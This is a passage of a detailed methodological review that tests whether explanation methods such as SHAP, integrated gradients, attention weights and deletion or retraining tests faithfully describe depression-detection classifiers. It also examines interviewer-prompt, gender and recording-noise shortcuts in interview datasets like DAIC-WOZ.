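Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, call their explanations causal. Their classifier, PsyGAT, represents an interview as a chain of utterances and tags each one with any of eight kinds of psychological expression, such as hopelessness or fatigue. After training PsyGAT, they trained a second model, Causal-PsyGAT, which takes an utterance that expresses a symptom and ranks the surrounding utterances by how likely they are to have contributed to that symptom. It learned this from utterances annotated as causes, but the paper doesn't say who annotated them.

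On DAIC-WOZ, the second model ranked an annotated cause first 46.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for GPT-5. (The first figure is from the paper's tables; its text gives 55.6%.) The second model ranked an annotated cause in the top five 99.0% of the time, but that figure is for a window of three utterances on each side, which gives at most six candidates. With one annotated cause among six candidates, a random ranking would put it in the top five 83% of the time.

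A bigger problem is that the annotations record what led a participant to say something, which bears on why the person feels as they do, not on why the classifier gave its score. Causal-PsyGAT's training objective doesn't include the classifier's score, so it would produce the same rankings even if someone reversed PsyGAT's last step so that it labeled every depressed participant healthy and every healthy one depressed.

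The second model works from PsyGAT's internal representations of the utterances, which can contain information that PsyGAT doesn't use for its prediction. PsyGAT also reads each answer together with the interviewer's question, whereas the explanation ranks only what the participant said, so it can't show that the classifier relied on a question. Vyalla and colleagues say that the method identifies symptoms' "prospective contribution to the final diagnostic decision", but nothing in the way they trained or tested it supports that.

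### Agreement between attribution methods

Comparing explanation methods with one another at least involves the classifier, since each method has to run it or use its internals. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network on EEG recordings from 70 patients with major depression and 70 healthy people. It classified 91% of them correctly. They used five methods to rank the 19 electrodes by importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

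Integrated gradients and GradCAM, a method based on gradients in one of the network's later layers, had a tau of 0.93. The 19 electrodes form 171 pairs, so a tau of 0.93 means the two methods ordered about six pairs differently. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, which means it ordered roughly 50 pairs differently from each of them.

The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks. GradCAM is good at locating important moments but not important electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with a method that multiplies the input by the gradient. Integrated gradients uses much of the same arithmetic, so the two methods are likely to agree even where that arithmetic is misleading.

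The tau of 0.89 between integrated gradients and permutation importance is more informative, because permutation importance measures how much the output changes when one electrode's signal is shuffled among recordings. The agreement suggests that integrated gradients ranks the electrodes roughly by how much the network's output depends on them. However, the rankings average over many people, so they don't show what mattered for any one patient. Shuffling can also combine signals from different people's heads, and such combinations were not in the training data.

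It would also be a mistake to reject DeepSHAP's ranking because other methods disagree with it. Šarčević and Frid combine all five methods into a consensus ranking, which effectively counts gradient arithmetic twice. DeepSHAP compares each recording with 40 random samples from the training data, while integrated gradients compares it with a blank or random signal. Because these comparisons differ, both rankings could be correct.

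Šarčević and Frid found that the explanation methods emphasized frontal, temporal and posterior regions, especially on the right, and that this broadly fits earlier EEG research on depression. Those regions include all but three of the electrodes on a standard 19-electrode cap, so some agreement with that research was likely. Šarčević and Frid also caution that stable rankings don't guarantee that the methods capture how the model makes its predictions.

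A shortcut could also produce the same agreement. The men with depression were on average nine years older than the healthy men. The healthy group took no psychiatric medication, which patients with moderate to severe depression often take. Age and medication both affect EEG recordings. If the network relied on either, all five methods might agree on the electrodes that carried that signal, and a psychiatrist would still find the map a plausible picture of depression.

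### Why agreement can't establish faithfulness

A made-up interview classifier shows how both kinds of agreement can fail together. Suppose Ellie asks a follow-up question when someone reports poor sleep. The classifier starts with a score of 0.30, then adds 0.25 if she asks that question and 0.05 if the participant mentions early waking. It flags anyone who scores above 0.50.

| Change to the transcript | Output | Flagged? |
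|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | yes |
| remove "I wake at four" | 0.55 | yes |
| remove Ellie's follow-up question | 0.35 | no |

The person was flagged because of Ellie's question, but the heatmap covers only the participant's words. It gives the deepest red to the highest score among them, so "I wake at four" is deep red. A clinician still approves of the heatmap, since early waking is a well-known symptom of depression. Because the parts of this classifier simply add up, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the phrase the same correct score, +0.05.

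The clinician compared the highlighted words with clinical knowledge of depression, not with the classifier. People with depression talk about their symptoms, so any method that highlights symptoms will look sensible on their transcripts.

Methods can also agree on a score that hides a large effect. Under the rule that flags people with exactly one of two symptoms, removing either symptom from a patient who has both would change the decision, but SHAP gave both symptoms zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero in a smooth version of the rule, because the gradient for each symptom falls steadily from +1 at a baseline of neither symptom to −1 at the patient. LIME gives zero too if all the altered copies count equally.

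It is reasonable to trust a result more when several instruments give it, if the instruments are likely to go wrong in different ways. But attribution methods often share a baseline, a reliance on gradients, or the assumption that each word contributes separately, and an error from any of these will appear in all the methods that share it. Researchers who intervened on models' internal representations have found methods that agreed well with one another but poorly with the measured effects.

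### What agreement is good for

Agreement is still worth checking, partly because it takes little effort. If the top ten words for a depressed participant are "the", "um" and other filler, the result needs investigating, because the explanation method may be faulty or the classifier may be using hesitation or an accident of transcription. Low overlap with the marked words would have been a useful warning about the network that flagged practically every tweet, even though it revealed little about LIME.

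Large disagreements between methods are similarly useful because they show a developer that a patient's heatmap depends on the method chosen, which a single heatmap would hide. The developer can't tell from the disagreement which method is right, but can use it to choose the cases most worth testing by changing the input and running the classifier again.

Clinicians' ratings are the right evidence for whether an explanation is usable. A quotation labelled with a symptom takes seconds to check against the transcript, and the ratings of R-GCRED suggest that readers value this. Clinicians can also catch errors that no test of the classifier would find, such as a quotation about a relative's insomnia recorded as the patient's symptom. The judges in Bao and colleagues' study rejected about a third of the explanations, which a developer should want to know before showing them to clinicians, even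 if every explanation was perfectly faithful to the classifier.

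## Tests that delete or mask the highlighted input

A more direct check is to remove the highlighted words from the transcript and run the classifier again. This doesn't require a clinician, and the result depends on the classifier, unlike overlap with the words an expert marked.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the two standard measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text tasks in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class after reading the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

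comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its output. It should have a sufficiency near zero, because those words should be nearly enough by themselves. (The name is confusing, since a lower number means that the words are more sufficient.)

Suppose that a depression classifier gives these outputs for one participant:

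| What the classifier reads | Output |
|---|---|
| the whole transcript | 0.82 |
| the transcript without the highlighted words | 0.74 |
| only the highlighted words | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08, which looks bad, and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02, which looks good. Both results make sense if the transcript contains the same evidence twice, for example if the participant described feeling hopeless in the highlighted words and again in different words ten minutes later. Either passage alone would then be nearly enough to produce the original score, as either symptom was for the "either" classifier.

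The classifier may instead give a high score to almost any text. Running an empty transcript can test this. If the two parts of the transcript simply added to the score, the highlighted words would contribute 0.08 and the rest 0.02, so an empty transcript would score 0.72. If it does score 0.72, neither part matters much and there is little for a heatmap to explain. If it scores 0.30, the highlighted words alone raise the score by 0.50 and the remaining words alone raise it by 0.44, but together they raise it by only 0.52, which is strong evidence that the two parts are redundant.

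Sufficiency can also be negative. In the imaginary sleep classifier, keeping only the two red phrases raises the score from 0.60 for the full answer to 0.70, because it removes "work is fine", which lowers the score. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found negative sufficiency in real models. They tested four small language models on six tasks, using words that people had marked as evidence. For one model, ModernBERT, the average sufficiency was negative overall. They suggest reading sufficiency as the effect of the rest of the text, which seems right because that is the text the test removes.

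DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their measures were the best ones.

### Deletion curves and random deletions

A heatmap scores every word, so testers must choose how many words count as highlighted. A deletion curve avoids relying on a single cutoff by removing the top 1% of words, then the top 2%, and so on, and plotting the model's output at each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall steeply at the start. An insertion curve starts with a text missing the top words and restores them.

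Researchers often average the score over several highlight sizes to get one number. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) averages over the top one to five words for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. It also uses the logarithm of the probability, which turns the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 into 0.10 instead of 0.08. Scores with the same name are therefore often not comparable across papers.

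A fall in the score also needs a baseline. If deleting any 50 words from an interview lowers the score by about 0.07, a fall of 0.08 after deleting 50 highlighted words is little evidence that those words matter more than others. The control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen words many times and check whether deleting the highlighted words has a clearly larger effect. Random words include many like "the" and "um", so a stricter control would delete other meaningful phrases of the same length.

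Explanations can fail these tests. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts. Averaged over five training runs, it classified about 83% of 48 test transcripts correctly. They ranked the words using integrated gradients, masked the top ones, and then restored them. The effects on the dementia score were weak or went in the wrong direction. Many of the top words came from the speaking task or from transcription conventions.

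This doesn't prove that integrated gradients misdescribed the classifier, because the evidence may have been spread thinly over many words. The classifier also predicts by filling in a masked word at the end of a prompt, so extra masks in the transcript may have disrupted its predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing words. But nobody should show a clinician those heatmaps as the reasons for the score.

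Heatmaps that look more plausible to experts can do worse on deletion tests. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) trained networks to recognise from brain scans what people were doing or experiencing, such as moving a foot or feeling pain. They used a deletion test of faithfulness, which checked whether a method had found the brain areas that the network needed. Integrated gradients and similar methods did better on this test than simpler gradient methods, but their maps generally looked less like the results of a standard brain-imaging analysis.

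### Unfamiliar text and retraining

Deleting words damages the text as well as removing evidence. A classifier trained only on complete interviews may therefore change its output because the text is unfamiliar. Kamp and colleagues note that the leftover text is often ungrammatical and can make models behave irregularly. The problem is probably worst for sufficiency tests, which may leave 20 words of a 2,000-word interview.

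Masking replaces each word with a neutral symbol, which preserves the text's length. Kamp and colleagues found that masking and deletion gave similar scores, which is mildly reassuring, although both could mislead in the same way. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses Zhao and Aletras's gentler test, a soft version of comprehensiveness. It randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent each word inside the network, and more of them for words with higher attribution scores. No word has to disappear completely, but the training data didn't contain partly erased words either.

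A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier again on damaged text. Hooker and others developed this method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for images. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text as follows:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the words in every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
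4. Do the same with 10% of words chosen at random, and compare.
5. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on.

A new model trained on text with the highlighted words masked has seen masks throughout its training, so masked text is no longer outside its training distribution. If it performs worse than a model trained on randomly masked text, the attribution method found words that carried useful information.

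Redundant words can still make a faithful explanation fail the test. If the method masks every "hopeless", the new model may learn to use "no future" instead and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues therefore use the newly trained model to rank the remaining words again after each round. "No future" is now important, so the next round masks it. On a diabetes dataset, the plain gradient passed only this recursive version of the test.

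Across eight datasets and two types of network, no attribution method was consistently the best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation. Because the results depended on both the model and the task, a good result on film reviews is weak evidence that heatmaps of depression interviews are faithful.

Retraining also tests only whether a newly trained model does worse without the masked words, but the clinician is using the old model, which may have relied on something else. The result is an average over a test set, so it doesn't show whether one patient's heatmap is faithful. The test also takes a lot of computation, and Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP, which takes too long to compute for every text. With only 107 training interviews, as in DAIC-WOZ, chance differences between training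 runs could easily be larger than the effect of the missing words.

### Deletion tests on depression classifiers

Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, report one of the most impressive-looking results. Their classifier scores Reddit posts and adjusts its representation of each post using similar ones, including posts by other people. They deleted the 1, 3, 5 or 10 words with the highest SHAP values and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. The drop in confidence correlated with the sum of the deleted words' SHAP values at r = 0.89, and they conclude that the explanations are faithful to the classifier's decision process.

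That conclusion is too strong. Ten top words have a larger total SHAP value than one, and deleting ten words will usually lower the confidence more than deleting one, even if the ranking is mediocre. Combining results from the four deletion sizes would therefore produce a positive correlation almost automatically. A correlation also ignores scale, so r would still be 0.89 if every drop in confidence were a tenth of its actual size. Deleting random words would have shown how much of the effect came from the number of words deleted, but Karthiga and colleagues report no such control.

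When the classifier was trained ten times from different random starting points, the SHAP values of the 20 most important words correlated between runs at r = 0.94 on average. This shows that the explanations are stable, but not that they are faithful to the model, since a fixed list of gloomy words with fixed scores would have a correlation of 1.

The words aren't the whole input, either. In one of their examples, the text part of the system considered "Nothing matters anymore, I'm broken inside" high-risk. The final score was lower because the system had linked the post to others about music and entertainment. A heatmap of the words can't show this, and the deletion test removed only words. (The training labels were also "suicide" and "non-suicide", based on the forum and on explicit suicidal language. Karthiga and colleagues argue that these labels are a reasonable stand-in for depression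 risk.)

Prakrankamanant, Watanabe and Chuangsuwanich (2025), in *Explainable Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining*, changed the classifier itself. Their starting model, the Dual Encoder, gives each part of an interview an attention weight and tends to concentrate on a few parts. They trained a second copy while hiding some of the sentences that the first had weighted most heavily, which forced the second to spread its attention. They tried this on interviews with 84 Thai patients and on DAIC-WOZ.

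Their main measure of explainability, Recall@k, is the share of expert-marked sentences that are among the k% of sentences with the highest attention weights. It was available only for the Thai interviews and only for depressed mood:

| Sentences counted | Random order | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| top 20% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| top 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

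The random column gives the recall expected by chance, and the original model barely beats it. The retrained model does better, but only modestly, and the gain is in plausibility, since Recall@k compares the weights with an expert's opinion. In one interview, the original model's top three sentences included a complaint that the app was a little difficult to use, while the retrained model's included feeling sad from time to time. The retrained model's list is more plausible, but the original list may have accurately shown which sentences the original, worse model used.

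Prakrankamanant and colleagues also ran a deletion test with a random control. They dropped the sentences with the highest attention weights and measured how much the error in predicted severity grew. On both datasets, the error grew most when they dropped the sentences chosen by the retrained model. This is some evidence about faithfulness, but it is imperfect because the test measures error rather than the change in the output. If the model had overestimated someone's depression, removing the sentence responsible would make the prediction more accurate, which would count against the explanation.

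An explanation also has to be computed on the right classifier. In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) combined text with facial and voice measurements from 180 DAIC-WOZ participants. Their late-fusion system averages the probabilities from three separate models, one for each kind of input. They applied SHAP and LIME to a different type of model, XGBoost, which receives all the inputs together (early fusion). SHAP attributed 51.0% of the importance to text, 43.5% to voice and 5.5% to the face. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti state that these figures do not explain the final ensemble.

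For the ensemble, they shuffled one kind of input at a time among participants and measured the loss of performance. They did the same for LightGBM, another early-fusion model and their best by one measure. The rankings differed:

| Model and measure | Text | Face | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, share of SHAP credit | 51.0% | 5.5% | 43.5% |
| LightGBM, fall in AUC | 0.006 | 0.057 | 0.005 |
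| Late fusion, fall in AUC | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a random depressed participant above a random non-depressed one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Shuffling the face input lowered AUC the most in both of the other models, so the SHAP figures, which suggest that the face hardly mattered, do not describe the whole project.

The paper describes shuffling as associational, not causal. That is right for the question of what each kind of input contributes to detecting depression, but shuffling is still an intervention on the model's input. The more serious limitation is that shuffling measures lost performance, and both models had an average AUC of only about 0.55. A model can rely heavily on an uninformative input, and shuffling that input would change many people's scores without making the model any worse. The last step of the late-fusion system needs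 no explanation method, because each kind of input contributes exactly a third of its own probability, which the software could print.

### The attention dispute and AtteFa

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took trained networks that gave each word a single attention weight. They kept the rest of each network fixed and searched for replacement weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave essentially the same output, so a heatmap of either set would seem to explain the prediction equally well.

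Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace's experiment had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them, so the network might never produce the replacement weights for any text. Jain and Wallace had also searched for replacement weights separately for each text, which is much easier than finding one network that produces such weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second network, the adversary, to copy the first one's outputs while using different attention weights. According to Madsen and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention could not change much without affecting performance, but Pruthi and others found in a similar experiment that it could.

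The adversary also has problems. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that it has to copy the first network's mistakes, so it tends to learn the same patterns in the data and develop similar attention. If it does attend to different words, those words may be an equally good explanation. Madsen and colleagues add that the adversary has a different training goal, so it is no longer the model that anyone wanted to explain.

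AtteFa, which Amini and Kosseim introduced in 2022, turns the adversary into a score. For each person, let Δ be the absolute difference between the two networks' outputs. Let D be the difference between their attention weights, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Then:

AtteFa = average over people of min(Δ ÷ D, 1)

If the adversary's attention is very different (D = 0.9) but its output differs by only 0.045, the person's score is 0.05. The attention weights could have been almost anything with little effect on the output, so they explain little. A high score means that the adversary's attention couldn't change without its output changing too.

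Amini and Kosseim (2025) applied AtteFa to eRisk, a series of shared tasks on detecting mental health risks from people's Reddit posts, in *From Posts to Predictions*. Their classifier gives each post one attention weight and takes a weighted average of the posts. For depression, AtteFa was 0.50 when the adversary started from random settings and 0.49 when it started from the trained classifier. They interpret this as a high degree of faithfulness, because the adversary's outputs were off by about 0.46 on average once its attention had moved.

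There is reason to doubt this. Only 98 of the 1,400 people in the test set were labelled "at risk", and the reported precision and recall imply that the classifier flagged about 109. If most of the others had low scores, an adversary that gave everyone a zero would have been off by much less than 0.46, whatever its attention weights, and would have made the classifier's attention look unfaithful. The actual adversary seems to have copied the classifier poorly, so the 0.5 may reflect the adversary's training more than the classifier's attention.

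Their deletion test is more convincing. For each person the classifier flagged for depression, they removed the posts with the highest attention weights, one at a time, until the decision changed. This took a median of 1.04% of the person's posts and a mean of 4.92%. For someone with 500 posts, 1% is about five. A history missing five posts is still ordinary input, so unfamiliar input is much less of a worry here than when words are cut from sentences.

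Amini and Kosseim don't report removing random posts, though it would be surprising if five random posts out of 500 usually had the same effect. A small change in score would also be enough to move people just above the cutoff below it. Amini and Kosseim acknowledge that they used the test data to decide when to stop training and where to put the cutoff. The result is still reasonable evidence that the classifier's decisions depended on the posts it weighted most, but it doesn't identify which words in those posts mattered.

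### The causal question that deletion answers

Deleting words from a transcript is an intervention, so the resulting change in the classifier's output is a causal effect. But it is only the effect of removing those words from that transcript in that particular way, with all the other words left in place. Sufficiency tests measure the effect of removing everything except the highlighted words. Removing words in a different way, or leaving different words in place, can give a different result, and both results can be correct.

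This matters when the explanation comes from SHAP, because SHAP is built from deletions. In a text of d words, one term in a word's Shapley value, with weight 1/d, is the change in output when that word is added to all the others. This equals the word's comprehensiveness if both calculations replace missing words in the same way. The other terms make the same comparison with some of the other words missing too. A deletion test of SHAP therefore checks whether an average over many deletions predicts the effect of a few particular ones, which it did not for "tired all day". Even a good result is not independent confirmation. A method that scored each word by deleting it would pass a one-word deletion test perfectly, and strange, broken text affects both SHAP and the deletion test.

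Clinicians are usually interested in symptoms, but deleting words does not delete a symptom. After "I'm tired all day" is removed, the transcript may still contain "I've got no energy" and Ellie's follow-up question about it. Deleting every mention would produce an interview in which tiredness never came up, not one in which the participant says they feel rested. Deletion can also add a symptom, as when removing "don't" from "I don't feel hopeless" leaves "I feel hopeless". Finding out what the classifier would have done with a patient who wasn't tired requires rewriting what the patient says.

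## Classifiers that use the interviewer's questions as a shortcut

If a classifier reads both the interviewer's and the participant's words, a heatmap of only the participant's words can do well on deletion tests and still miss the main reason for a score. Several research groups working with DAIC-WOZ had given their models the prompts from Ellie, the interviewer, along with the answers, because an answer is hard to interpret without its question. They generally reported better results than groups that used the answers alone. Burdisso and colleagues suspected that the prompts revealed the label.

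### Training on one speaker at a time

The classifiers were a Longformer, which is a transformer built for long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links interviews to the words in them and ignores word order. One version of each was trained on only the participant's words, and another on only the words of Ellie, the interviewer.

They report macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged people who are depressed with the share of depressed people whom the classifier flags. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for people who are not depressed. The development set has only 35 interviews, so it is possible to work out from the published scores how many people each classifier got right:

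| Classifier | Text | Macro F1 | Depressed people flagged (of 12) | Others flagged (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | participant | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
| GCN | participant | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| GCN | Ellie | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |

For the GCN, the advantage of using Ellie's questions is a difference of one person. All four scores are also the best from a search over training settings, so they are probably too high. Still, it is remarkable that a classifier can do this well without seeing any of the participant's words.

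Burdisso and colleagues then trained the Longformer on half of each interview. Training on the second half of Ellie's prompts gave an F1 of 0.84, the same as training on all of them, while the first half gave 0.60. The difference was much smaller for the participant's words, 0.73 against 0.67.

### How a follow-up question gives away the label

The GCN assigns a probability of depression to each word as well as to each interview. Burdisso and colleagues called a word a keyword if the network associated it more with depression than with no depression, and they plotted where the keywords fell in every interview. The participants' keywords were scattered throughout, while Ellie's fell in narrow bands, mostly in the second half, where she asks about past mental health problems.

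In one interview, Ellie asks whether the participant has been diagnosed with depression. She then asks how long ago, whether the participant still goes to therapy, and why they stopped. The GCN classified this person using four of Ellie's questions, which did not include the one about having a diagnosis. That makes sense, because Ellie can ask anyone that question, but she asks "how long ago were you diagnosed" only after a yes. Someone who reads only her side of the conversation can therefore tell what the participant answered.

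A psychiatrist would want to know about a past diagnosis, but this participant was diagnosed at about age ten, and the PHQ-8 covers the last two weeks. A screening tool is also most useful for finding people who haven't been diagnosed yet, and an interviewer who followed a different script might never provide the cue.

The keyword heatmaps located the shortcut, and retraining on half-interviews supported this finding. A heatmap of only the participant's words would have hidden the shortcut, as it did for the made-up classifier that responded to Ellie's question about sleep. Here the participant mentions a therapist, a psychiatrist and missing a lot of school, and a clinician could easily accept these as the reasons for the score.

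Including Ellie's words might not be enough either, because a question about therapy looks normal in any single interview. The pattern is much easier to see across many interviews. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) similarly pooled heatmaps from many images, which revealed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them.

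### The evidence from other datasets

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on ANDROIDS and E-DAIC and added results for the held-out test interviews. The macro F1 scores were:

| Interviews | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
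| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's.

The ANDROIDS result is the most striking, especially since the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The GCN's keywords came from questions about family, work and how the person had spent the last week. However, ANDROIDS has no transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues ran speech recognition on the audio between the participant's turns. They used the same method for E-DAIC, and one of their examples has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", almost certainly a transcription error. If the software sometimes turns silence or background noise into words, an "interviewer-only" classifier might be detecting differences in the recordings. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge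 that errors in transcription and in separating the speakers could affect the comparison.

Watawana and colleagues call the bias "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on the type of model, but their results support a weaker claim. In all three datasets, at least one type of model can predict the label fairly well from the interviewer's words. Whether those words work better than the participant's depends on the model and the test set. Even on the same 35 development interviews, the Longformer's gap between the two was 0.12 in the 2024 study and 0.02 in this one.

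The reversal on the DAIC-WOZ test set is large. The scores imply that the interviewer-only Longformer flagged just 3 of the 14 depressed participants, while the participant-only version flagged 7. Watawana and colleagues suggest that models which read words in context may rely less on the shortcut. This explanation is hard to accept because the interviewer-only version had only the prompts as input. The researchers had also picked the Longformer configuration that did best on the 35 development interviews, and an advantage found that way can easily fail to carry over to the test set.

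The test set is also small, with only 47 interviews. For one classifier tested on 45 of them, *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* reports a macro F1 of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.77). An interval that wide would cover both 0.53 and 0.68, so the reversal is a good reason to doubt the general claim, but not to conclude that the Longformer is immune.

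### Why one-speaker training doesn't show reliance

Training a classifier on Ellie's words alone shows that her words in the dataset are sufficient to predict the label, but it doesn't show that a classifier given both speakers' words relies on hers.

Two classifiers that receive the full conversation could be equally accurate and flag the same people, even if one uses only Ellie's follow-up questions and the other uses only what participants say about their diagnosis. The results in the two tables come from other models, so a clinic couldn't use them to tell which of the two it had bought.

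*Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) compares models trained on the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech or both. A small model did about as well with the interviewer's speech alone as with both, and the paper concludes that this model "relies mostly on the interviewer segments". That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because a model trained on both could have learned to use the participant's speech wherever the two carry the same information.

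Reliance on Ellie can be calculated for one combined classifier. Burdisso and colleagues joined their participant and Ellie GCNs with a rule that flags a person only if both networks do, which raised macro F1 to 0.90. The scores imply that the participant network flagged 15 people and the combination flagged 11. Ellie's network therefore removed four flags, three of them from people who were not depressed. Her prompts changed 4 of the 35 decisions, which is a measured effect on the combined classifier. But most systems mix the two speakers inside a single network, where this calculation is not possible.

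*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to testing reliance in a single network, because it changes the input to a fixed model. Lin had 11 language models rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews using many different instructions and scoring methods, without training them on the labels. Giving a model the full dialogue instead of only the participant's speech changed 17% of its decisions when it had to select the same number of people each time. But the questions also make the answers easier to understand, since "no absolutely not" means little by itself, so the 17% includes the effect of legitimate context as well as any shortcut. For comparison, reversing the letters that stood for the possible answers changed 21% of decisions.

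Lin also gave the models only the interviewer's speech. The median AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so the follow-up questions carried a little information about the label even for models that had not trained on the dataset. This bears on Ishikawa and Duke (2026), *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, in which the classifier receives a single score from a language model that has read both speakers. Ishikawa and Duke argue that the shortcut Burdisso and colleagues described can't arise, because the language model never trained on the labels. It couldn't have learned which of Ellie's prompts go with which label, but it could still infer that someone Ellie asks about therapy has probably had therapy.

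### The prompt-swap test

To find out whether a classifier relies on the prompts, one has to change them and leave everything else alone:

1. Take the finished classifier that reads both speakers, and don't retrain it.
2. Run it on a participant's full transcript and record the output.
3. Keep every word the participant said, but replace Ellie's prompts with those from the interview of someone with the opposite label.
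4. Run the classifier again and record the change.
5. Repeat with prompts from someone who has the same label as the participant.
6. Average over many replacement interviews and many participants.

The fifth step is the control. After any swap, some questions no longer fit their answers, and a classifier might react to the muddle itself. Prompts from a person with the same label should cause about as much muddle without changing what the prompts reveal about the label. Made-up results for one depressed participant might look like this:

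| Ellie's prompts come from | Output |
|---|---|
| the participant's own interview | 0.72 |
| other depressed people's interviews | 0.68 |
| non-depressed people's interviews | 0.35 |

The muddle accounts for a fall of about 0.04 in the classifier's output, and the label information in the prompts accounts for another 0.33. If the last two outputs had both been 0.68, the classifier would not have been using that information for this participant, even if Ellie's words alone predict the label well.

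A simpler version replaces every prompt with a stock line such as "could you tell me more about that?" This removes useful context as well as the shortcut, and an interview in which Ellie says the same line 60 times is unlike anything in the training data. I would therefore put more weight on the swap, although running both takes little effort.

Neither version fully removes the effect of Ellie's choices. If she asks someone about a diagnosis, they will talk about it, and those words remain in the transcript. Ishikawa and Duke found that text classifiers on E-DAIC gave much higher scores to passages dense with symptoms than to other passages from the same person, while audio classifiers' scores hardly changed. So a participant-only classifier may depend partly on which topics came up, which the interviewer partly controls.

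The two studies of interviewer prompts compare separately trained models, and neither tests a model by swapping the prompts. Their comparisons are enough to warn people about the dataset, but not to show what any particular classifier uses.

### Gender, timing and background noise

Leaving out Ellie's words doesn't remove every shortcut. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* leaves them out, but its best single classifier on the development set uses 24 timing measurements, including the length of Ellie's turns. The paper warns that her timing may partly reflect which prompts the operator chose, and it recommends versions that use only the participant's timing or control for the prompts.

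Gender is another possible cue. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, report that 17 of the 44 women in the DAIC-WOZ training set are depressed (39%), compared with 14 of the 63 men (22%). A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by recognising a woman's voice. When they trained an existing audio classifier on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women, its average F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539, which suggests that the original version had used gender. Classifiers that worked from the raw sound changed less, and some improved slightly. Like one-speaker training, this experiment compares two trained models and doesn't measure how either model's output would change if only the speaker's gender changed.

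*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that receive gender as an explicit input. Depression rates in the test set are almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men, yet one classifier flagged women 2.6 times as often as men. The paper's correction estimates what the model would predict from gender alone and subtracts it. After the correction, the ratio of women to men flagged was 0.72, so the classifier flagged men more often. A more direct check would be to flip the gender input, keep the recording the same and measure how much the score changes, although this would still miss the effect of gender on the voice.

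In audio, the shortcut may be the recording conditions rather than anyone's speech. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a classifier on only the speech of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, then tested it on only the interviewers' speech. It classified 83.1% of the recordings correctly. A classifier trained on only the silent parts reached 98.9%, which fell to 63.1% after they reduced the background noise and evened out the volume. The two groups had evidently been recorded in different conditions. A heatmap over the participant's words would not reveal this shortcut, because the noise is present behind all of them.

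### Do people notice a shortcut they don't expect?

Burdisso and colleagues already suspected that the classifier was using the interviewer's prompts as a shortcut when they drew their heatmaps. Researchers test whether heatmaps help people who don't already suspect a shortcut by planting one in the training data and seeing who finds it. These experiments mostly use images, not interviews.

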